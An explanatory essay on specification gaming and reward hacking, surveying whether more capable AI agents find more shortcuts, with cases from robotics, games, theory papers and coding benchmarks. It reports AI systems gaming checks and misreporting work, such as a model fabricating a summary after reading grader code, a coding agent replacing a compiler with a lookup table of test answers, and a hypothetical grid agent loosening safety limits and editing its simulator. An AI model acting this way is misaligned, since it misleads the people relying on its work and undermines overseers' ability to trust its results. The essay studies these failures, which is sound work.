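# How an AI agent's capability affects the shortcuts it finds to a stated objective

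## What a shortcut is, and how a stated objective differs from the intended goal

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial agent that meets its literal objective without achieving what the person who set the objective wanted. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, whose researchers had by then collected about 60 examples. People can rarely give an agent their actual aim, so they give it an instruction, a score or a test that stands for the aim. The two can diverge, and how far they diverge may depend on how capable the agent is.

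In one of DeepMind's examples, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red Lego brick and set it on a blue one. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. This training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained an agent to stack two bricks with a robot arm. When both bricks started on the table, the agent learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for earlier steps: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the red brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1.0 for the stack. The reward program counted the brick as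 grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, because the researchers assumed the arm would then have to be holding it. But one version mistakenly measured the height of the brick's bottom face. The agent turned the brick upside down, which raised that face above the threshold, and received the grasping reward without picking the brick up.

DeepMind's post gives the impression that the reward grew with height. Krakovna corrected this in reply to a reader's comment, explaining that the agent received a fixed bonus once the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm. This explains why the agent only flipped the brick. Setting it upside down on top of the blue one would have raised the face further, but it would have taken more effort and earned the same bonus.

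The stated objective is the instruction, reward or test that the agent receives, in this case a reward for getting a brick's face above 3 cm. The intended goal is what the person who set the objective wanted, a red brick on a blue one. Height was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal or for a step towards it. Flipping the brick was a shortcut because it scored well on the stated objective without achieving the intended goal. Lifting the brick and stacking it was the honest route, which scores well because it achieves the goal.

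The fault lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flip is a good sign for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a reward. It is still a failure for someone who wants stacked bricks. The same learning method eventually produced policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### Proxies under pressure

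A shortcut can arise even when the objective has no mistake as obvious as a wrong reference point. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained on the game's own score, because the score was available and easy to measure and they assumed it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

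Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the more general wording to Strathern.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Roughly, if huge gaps are rare enough, the highest scores still come mostly from good outcomes, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from cases where the measure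 is badly wrong, such as the lagoon full of reappearing targets. Earlier proofs assumed that the size of the gap was independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the nature of the effect stays the same when both goal and gap have thin tails.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimisation, then fail with little warning once the optimisation is strong enough to reach situations unlike any in which the proxy tracked the goal. Testing an objective with a weak agent may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will hold up with a strong one.

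### A flawed reward or a leaky environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them newly reported by the researchers involved. Because the sample includes only behaviour that surprised someone, it cannot show how common shortcuts are, but it is useful for seeing where they come from. In some cases the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the rules but is rewarded for the wrong thing. In others the reward may be reasonable, but the agent gets around the task by exploiting a bug or omission in the environment.

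Both appeared in one testbed, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy hit points or shields. This reward was flawed because units of one race in the game, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and strike again. In other experiments without such intermediate rewards, the scores rose and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. They later found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, after which the game's built-in computer player, a fairly competent fighter, took over the army. This flaw was in the environment, and the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

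Dharna and colleagues concede that the distinction is fuzzy. If the researchers had subtracted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward. The distinction is best used as a guide to where to make a repair.

A solution can be surprising without being a shortcut. In 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that went against what Go players learn from childhood. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and winning was both the stated objective and the intended goal. A solution can also fail the stated objective but serve the intended goal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test that a model failed as written although its solution served the user better. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum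 from the flipped brick to Move 37, and admit that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The judgment therefore depends on someone knowing what the goal was.

### Shortcuts worked out during a single task

The brick-flipping policy developed over many attempts, as training reinforced whatever behavior had earned reward. An agent built on a large language model can instead work out a shortcut during its first attempt at an objective, using what it learned in training and the tools it has been given. The model learns first from a large amount of text and then, in most current systems, from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions. A grader, which may be a test, a program, another model or a person, scores the work.

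Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a test that shows the process. The model must complete a set of small tasks, each described in its own file, but one of the files is empty. The instructions mention that the grader checks only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, opened the file containing the grader's code, saw that only the format counted, and invented a summary. Training may well have made such behaviour more likely, but the model worked out this particular shortcut during the run.

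Authors use these terms differently. Reward hacking is specification gaming where the stated objective is a reward or score. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. Cheating is a narrower term for a shortcut that also breaks a rule or a clear expectation of the task, as when a coding agent tampers with the tests its program has to pass. The arm that flipped the brick broke no rule, because its task had no rule about flipping.

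The invented summary also shows the difference between finding a shortcut and taking it, which is hard to see in the Lego case. For an agent that learns purely by trial and error, the two are nearly the same, because training reinforces any shortcut that it stumbles on and is rewarded for. A language model can notice that the grader checks only the format and still report the missing file. How often an agent takes a shortcut that it has found is its propensity. A low rate of gaming can therefore mean that an agent rarely finds shortcuts or that it rarely takes the ones it finds. Some of the weaker models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested had trouble making any progress on the data-entry jobs, so they couldn't reach the shortcut, and their results don't show whether they would have taken it. The researchers therefore designed tests in which the exploit takes little skill, so that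 they could compare propensity across strong and weak models. They acknowledge that such tests may miss the more complicated exploits of the strongest models.

### What capability adds

An agent is more capable if it has more actions and tools, perceives its surroundings better, knows more, plans further ahead, or searches more of the possible routes. Together these determine its reachable set, which is all the policies or plans it can find and carry out. Shortcuts and intended solutions can each fall inside or outside this set.

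One extra available action can be enough to make a shortcut possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that held the plasma steady in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by using magnetic coils that had another purpose. This worked, but it put a mechanical strain on the machine that no engineer would have accepted. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's set of actions and trained it again. Knowledge can also make shortcuts possible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that an agent that knows about its own situation, including which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, could choose to exploit a flawed objective only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

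The collection's clearest case of stronger search comes from NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. Klissarov and colleagues set an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and guided its exploration with a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but it did so without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called the yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. During hallucination, the game displays every creature as some other creature, changing at each step. Eventually a creature next to the agent appeared as the Oracle, and the reward program recorded a success. Earlier methods tested in the same environment had never found this shortcut. The researchers suggest that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful, which is a natural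 explanation but still a conjecture.

Greater ability can also make an agent less likely to take a shortcut. In Minecraft, an agent from OpenAI learned to exploit a recipe-book glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The reward program did not detect the glitch, and the item could not be used to make anything else. Another version of the agent, which had trained on the opening minutes of human games and had a better grasp of basic crafting, did not learn to do this. Dharna and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that can regularly go on to obtain more valuable items loses more reward over the whole game by having an unusable tool than it gains from the glitch.

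So we cannot infer the effect of capability from the definition of a shortcut. It depends on whether more shortcuts come within reach as agents improve, whether the agents take them, and whether people can repair the objective when they do. The answers to these three questions can differ. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues sketch a repair that also requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

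One view is that more capable agents find more shortcuts, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective that a poorer algorithm would never find. Another is that better models reduce the problem, because they understand more of what people mean and can more often do the task as intended. A third is that no stated objective can be complete, whatever the agent's capability, because whoever writes it will always leave out something that matters.

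## The case that capability adds shortcuts

Ngo and colleagues hold that rewards will become harder to specify correctly as agents get better at exploiting flaws in them. In their hypothetical examples, an agent rewarded for trading profits might do best through illegal market manipulation, and an agent rewarded for new scientific findings might do best by falsifying data. A weak agent could do neither. The general argument behind such examples has three steps and applies to any agent that chooses its behaviour by score.

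A more capable agent can reach every outcome a weaker one can, and more. This is close to true by definition, because an agent with an extra tool can leave it unused. It is less true of successive commercial models, since a new model may lose a skill that its predecessor had.

The best score in the larger set of routes therefore cannot be lower than the best score in the smaller one, because the larger set still contains the old best route. Real agents seldom find the best route, so a realistic version of the argument needs a further assumption. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that shifts probability towards states of the world that the agent values. The definition requires that the agent's expected score never falls as its optimising power grows.

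When the reward itself is flawed, as Dharna and colleagues put it, the new honest routes and the new shortcuts are both valid under the scoring rules. The objective doesn't distinguish between them, so an agent that chooses by score alone takes whichever route scores higher.

Suppose an agent has to make a slow program run faster, and the proxy is the speed that an automatic test measures. The table lists four routes, with invented numbers for each route's proxy score and its true value to the person who wants the program.

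| Agent | Route that newly comes within reach | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Tidy the code (honest) | 6 | 6 |
| Stronger | Store the answers to the test's inputs (shortcut) | 9 | 1 |
| Still stronger | Devise a better algorithm (honest) | 10 | 10 |
| Strongest | Alter the timer (shortcut) | 11 | 0 |

Each agent takes the highest-scoring route it can reach, which is the new one in every row. The proxy score rises from 6 to 9, 10 and 11, which looks like steady progress to anyone who watches only the score, but the true value goes from 6 to 1, 10 and 0. The third agent could still store the test's answers, but it uses the better algorithm because that scores higher.

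The result depends on the order in which agents become able to use each route. If no agent could alter the timer, the last step would never happen and greater capability would have solved the problem. If the second agent had been able to alter it, every later agent would have done so too, and nobody would have seen the better algorithm. The argument alone therefore shows that greater capability leads to a higher proxy score, but not that it leads to a worse outcome.

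### The missing premise

A proxy can give every output the wrong score and still do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs can't systematically make things worse. The same paper summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that optimise a model's output at the time of use. Depending on the conditions, true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

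To conclude that a higher score leads to a worse outcome, the argument must also assume that, among the very highest-scoring routes, shortcuts score higher than honest routes, and that they continue to do so as more routes come within reach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about very large gaps is one version of this premise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also compares the proxy's error with the true goal. In the settings it examines, optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail.

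A single error in an agent's values is enough to make it choose a bad outcome if the error ranks that outcome highest. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two options where only one train turns, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent's values match theirs for the first three options, but it assigns 1.0 to the crash.

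One optimiser in the paper favours each arrangement exponentially according to the agent's value for it. If all four arrangements start equally likely, the average value to people is 0.50. Applying the formula gives 0.49 at an optimising power of 1, 0.26 at a power of 10 and 0.01 at a power of 50, while the average on the agent's scale rises from 0.75 to almost 1. If the agent had valued the crash at 0.8, still a gross error, a powerful optimiser would have let both trains go straight.

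Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic proxy can pass any check that tolerates disagreement on even one state. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and the premise still needs some reason to think that errors collect near the top.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers one reason capability could add shortcuts when the grader is itself a trained model. Strong optimisation pushes the agent towards kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, and the grader responds to superficial features of those outputs. A grader that only runs tests has no training data, but its programmer probably had a limited range of solutions in mind too.

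Tools may be another reason that capability adds shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) treat the quality of an agent's work as a list of dimensions, only some of which the grader checks. Each tool adds at least one dimension (whether the agent used it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (whether the output of one suited the other). If every pair interacts, 4 tools add at least 10 dimensions and 20 tools add at least 210. Developers who check two dimensions per tool would therefore cover at most 80% of these dimensions with 4 tools, but at most about 19% with 20.

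Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They also prove that the agent puts less effort into whatever the grader leaves out than it would under the ideal division of effort. An agent with 20 tools may still do better work than an agent with 4. In their model, giving the agent more resources improves the work overall as long as the grader's coverage stays the same.

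Their argument about single overall scores is less convincing. They say such a score loses the most information because it gives the agent only one number to follow. But in their model, what the person wants is also one number, a weighted sum over all the dimensions, and an agent scored on exactly that sum would have no reason to neglect any of them. A score does damage when it omits or misweights things that matter, however many numbers the grader returns.

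### When a higher score can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask how good a proxy must be to guarantee that raising its score never lowers true value. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, even if it treats two policies as equal when one is really better.

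Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, even though they are worth twice as much.

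Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (together worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If it can also act at random, the previously unhackable proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise has an expected score of 0.5 on the proxy and an expected true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

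This happens because of the way reinforcement learning adds up reward. The value of a policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the policy's visit count, the expected number of times that it takes this action in this state, with later visits usually counting for less. The formula is linear in the visit counts, which means that it works like a shopping bill. The reward function is a list of prices, and the visit counts are the quantities in the basket.

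If two price lists differ in their relative prices, a shopper can always trade a little of one item for a little of another so that the bill rises on one list and falls on the other. This is impossible only if the lists are proportional or if every basket costs the same on one of them. An agent that can slightly change the probability of each action can make the same kind of trade, so being unhackable is an extremely strong condition.

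Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be unhackable on a set of policies only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value. The proof applies to any set containing at least one policy that can be varied slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings, in which the proxy is hardly a proxy in the ordinary sense. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) meets the condition. So does the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, so the result still holds when badly performing policies are excluded.

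For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The proof gradually changes the reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Before the ranking reverses, the pair becomes tied, and unhackability allows ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, as those of just two policies always do. The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the one a designer has written may still be hackable. The attic-only reward, for example, is hackable with just eight policies.

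Adding policies to the set can make an unhackable reward hackable, but never the reverse. A reward is hackable if the set contains a reversed pair, and any larger set that includes the original also includes that pair. A guarantee of unhackability for a small set therefore may not hold for a larger one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the repaired reward's own best policy and a reference policy, but adding a third policy could make the reward hackable.

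Hackability means only that a mistake is possible. In the speed example, the proxy becomes hackable when the second agent can store the test's answers, and it remains hackable for the third agent, which does the best work of the four. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition is too broad, because it treats high-value behaviour that scores badly as seriously as low-value behaviour that scores well. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change for no extra reward, but that gap in its objective is no cause for alarm. Their theorems also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

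*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis from flawed rewards to an agent's flawed predictions about its environment. An agent that plans with such predictions may pick a policy that looks better but is actually worse. A simple bound in the paper allows larger reversals of this kind when the agent plans further ahead. If the agent effectively looks 10 steps ahead, the bound is 100 times the error in its predictions for a single step. At 100 steps, it is 10,000 times that error. These are upper limits, and the actual reversals may be much smaller, but the error has to shrink a hundredfold to keep the same guarantee over a horizon ten times as long.

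Better predictions reduce that problem, but they don't correct a mistake in the objective. Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a systematically biased model of reward, improving its predictions could make matters worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which the outcome does get disastrously worse. Consequentialist objectives reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Rewarding an agent for curing cancer is consequentialist, whereas rewarding it for imitating doctors is not. Such objectives are attractive because the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve the outcome.

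In their model, the designer gives the agent a proxy for the value of every outcome. The agent then learns how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The main result needs three conditions. The designer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The true values of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing one outcome's value gives no information about another's. And how good an outcome is must be unrelated to whether the agent can bring it about.

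The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which it sets between the performance of two hypothetical robots. A humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialised neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest.

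They prove that maximising the proxy can keep the outcome above the safety threshold only if the proxy carries at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a fully informed agent, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these averages. D grows with the distance between the safety threshold and the result of maximising an arbitrary reward. Roughly, D measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome, and 1/p is the number of acceptable outcomes the designer must list in case most of them prove unattainable.

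Suppose, much as in their simplest case, that all outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent finds that group and takes the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy carries no information about that group, the agent's choice is no better than a random outcome, and nearly all random outcomes are bad. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, the proxy has to be informative about all billion.

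The amount of information required depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of an acceptable result, the formula gives about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte) in total. That is a lot of information to provide about one's preferences, but it isn't obviously impossible for developers who train models on vast amounts of human writing.

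Marklund and colleagues estimate far larger amounts. For a coding agent, they define an outcome as the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the bound depends on the information needed to find an acceptable outcome. If acceptable outcomes are at all common, this is much less than the information needed to describe a particular one.

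Random or simple behaviour is safe under these conditions because an agent needs knowledge to reach an extreme outcome. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted. A highly capable agent could do more harm if its reward depended on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes, which leaves the grid in danger of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch each of these failures after noticing it, but the paper argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

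However, the model assumes that ignorance is safe. In the simplest case, the authors stipulate that a random policy is more likely to produce an acceptable outcome than picking an outcome at random. That is reasonable for a grid that people already run well, but less so for a task in which clumsiness is itself dangerous.

More capability doesn't always make outcomes worse. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which states that however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, leads to better results than an agent with no information would achieve. This requires only the mild condition that, among the policies that look equally promising without information, some sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify the right degree of optimisation.

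A fixed consequentialist objective fairly describes some training, such as reinforcement learning that rewards a coding agent for passing tests. It is a less accurate description of a current model's training and deployment as a whole. During reinforcement learning, developers often keep the model close to its pretrained version, and they may stop training early. Marklund and colleagues count both practices as limits on capability. Once deployed, most models no longer learn and do not explicitly maximise any objective, though Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model might still behave as if it were maximising one.

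The objective can also change over time. A designer can correct it after watching the agent, and the agent can ask about outcomes when it is unsure of their value. Marklund and colleagues regard this continual updating as a possible solution, but they do not analyse it.

The condition that outcomes have independent values is harder to accept, because somebody who objects to one blackout will object to others. The authors therefore prove an extended version in which the agent generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes. They argue that the number of contingencies may remain just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But the value of one cluster still gives no information about the value of the next, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a good general grasp of what people want.

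### Shortcuts that need a minimum of ability

Some shortcuts require a minimum level of skill. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes cases from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and argues that no model from before 2024 could have carried out many of them, even if it had tried. The paper expects the rate of a difficult hack to rise sharply once models become able to carry it out, but calls the effect of further improvement an open question.

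The jump can come from steady improvement in the agent, even though it looks like the sudden arrival of a new behaviour. Suppose a shortcut takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right half the time will complete the shortcut in about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step, it will succeed in about 11% of attempts, and at 95%, in about 60%.

Better optimisation has produced such surprises in much simpler agents. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2021), whose agent for Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, began to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

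Training, as well as ability, may also explain the newer cases. According to the same post, nearly all of them come from models with extensive reinforcement learning. Such training may make a model more persistent or more attentive to how people evaluate it, and it may have rewarded hacking directly if some of the tasks had flawed rewards. These effects would raise the model's propensity to hack rather than its ability, and comparing two models that differ in both can't establish which caused a jump in hacking.

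Wang and Huang conjecture a different kind of threshold, beyond which an agent benefits from putting some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. More capability makes the person who set the task better off below this threshold but may make them worse off just above it, which they call a capability trap. They present this as a conjecture because the proof is incomplete and assumes that a grader covers no more of an agent's work, and perhaps less, as the agent becomes more capable.

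Honest solutions also have capability thresholds. Devising a better algorithm may take ten difficult steps too, and the same arithmetic applies. An agent that is just capable enough to alter the timer will do so if it can't yet devise the better algorithm, or if it can but the algorithm would score lower.

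## The case that better models shrink the problem

An agent that alters the timer only because it can't yet devise a better algorithm may have no reason to do so once it becomes more capable. People who expect better models to shrink the problem also point out that language models can work out what an instruction means, that developers can train models not to take shortcuts, and that capable models may be able to help repair faulty objectives.

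### Knowing what an instruction means

Older writing about this problem often compared an AI system to a genie that grants wishes literally. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the genie throws her out. Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky and Soares are leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

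Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence against this picture, because it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He did not expect near-future systems to fail badly at anything like the cauldron task.

Barnett's argument concerned what MIRI had called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is. A system could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might give deceptive answers or none. GPT-4 gave its judgements on request, and Barnett thought they reflected human values about as well as an average person's would. He concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answers as an adequate value function.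 In the Lego task, a model's judgement of whether the arm had stacked the bricks would replace the height threshold, and a flipped brick would presumably fail.

The best-known reply predates these language models. In "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013), Rob Bensinger argued that a superintelligent system could fully understand its programmers' values and still act on the flawed values they originally gave it. Telling the system to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't solve this, because the programmers have to write that instruction too, before the system can interpret what they mean.

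Barnett answers that people often misremember what the slogan means. Bensinger's genie goes against its makers' intentions because it cares too much about the objective it receives and maximises it exactly, not because it ignores the objective. So the failure comes at least partly from how the objective was specified, and a better way to specify what people want should help. Barnett distinguishes this from cases where an instruction captures what somebody wants but the recipient doesn't want to follow it. He claims progress only on specification, and says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

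Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He holds that getting something into a system's preferences is different from, and harder than, getting it into the system's predictions. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much developers must get right in the preferences. Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. A third objected that a language model could be built into the system, whereas the stranger would lack context and be slower than the system.

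Nobody in this exchange denies that a capable system can know the intended goal, but they disagree about how much that knowledge helps. Yudkowsky and Bensinger think that knowing the goal does not lead a system to pursue it, and that making it do so is the hard part. Barnett accepts that knowledge alone is not enough, but he thinks it gives developers a target they previously lacked.

A model that responds sensibly to a badly worded request is acting on its knowledge of what the person meant. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, grants that current models care about people's preferences, but sees the difficulty as making powerful systems care robustly, which means without competing aims, in new situations, and under much stronger optimisation. Models can also know what a person wants and not pursue it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a missing article, though it almost certainly did not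 think anyone wanted an invented one, and OpenAI's o3 has disavowed a shortcut of its own when asked about it.

I expect Barnett's argument to hold best for instructions in ordinary language, because developers train models to follow what such instructions mean. It is weaker where a score drives the training, since training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model knows what the score was for. Using a model's judgement as the score makes that judgement another proxy. Barnett considers the objection that safety needs better than human-level judgement, and calls that standard unreasonable. It may well be unreasonable for an adviser, but it seems less so for a model whose ratings a strong optimiser is trying to maximise, because a single bad outcome that the model rates highest is enough to cause the problem Cross and colleagues describe in their example of two trains.

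### Honest work becomes easier

A score-seeking agent takes a shortcut when it expects the shortcut to outscore honest work by more than enough to offset whatever counts against it, such as a risk of being penalised or a trained reluctance. Suppose the agent expects a score of 0.97 from the shortcut, and these deterrents count as much as losing 0.10 from the score. The shortcut is then equivalent to a score of 0.87, so an agent whose honest work would score 0.53 takes it, while one whose honest work would score 0.90 does not.

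This reasoning works well when the score has a ceiling that honest work can approach, such as the share of tests passed, but less well when the score is open-ended, such as speed, where altering the timer may beat any real improvement. It also assumes that the task stays the same. People tend to give more capable agents harder work, in which case h may not rise.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times within its budget. The researchers then run held-out tests that the agent has never seen.

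The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that people will use the program in such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so a correct program could do so too. The measure is

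gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues treat a positive gap as reward hacking. They tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source harness OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to develop further.

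Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but they differed sharply on the held-out tests. The researchers compared each model's average gap between the two scores with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps. No model closed the gap completely, and Claude Code's averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

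One run produced both an honest solution and a shortcut. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. During the search, it produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The outer program selected it because its visible score was higher. An agent able to write a real compiler that passed 98% of the visible tests would have had nothing to gain from the table.

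The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues report that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. Their abstract gives 28 points and describes this as growth in the gap, without mentioning the percentile. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21), and the researchers call it a coarse measure of how demanding a task is. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. If people respond to better agents by giving them larger programs to write, the larger tasks may offset some of the improvement.

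Giving the agent more time did not reliably shrink the gap. The gaps for Codex and Claude Code started fairly small but clearly grew later in the search. The worst cases persisted throughout and often became worse. When the outer program always kept the best version so far, the typical gap stayed flatter but never reached zero. Stronger models had smaller gaps here, but longer searches often had larger ones, even though search also makes an agent more capable.

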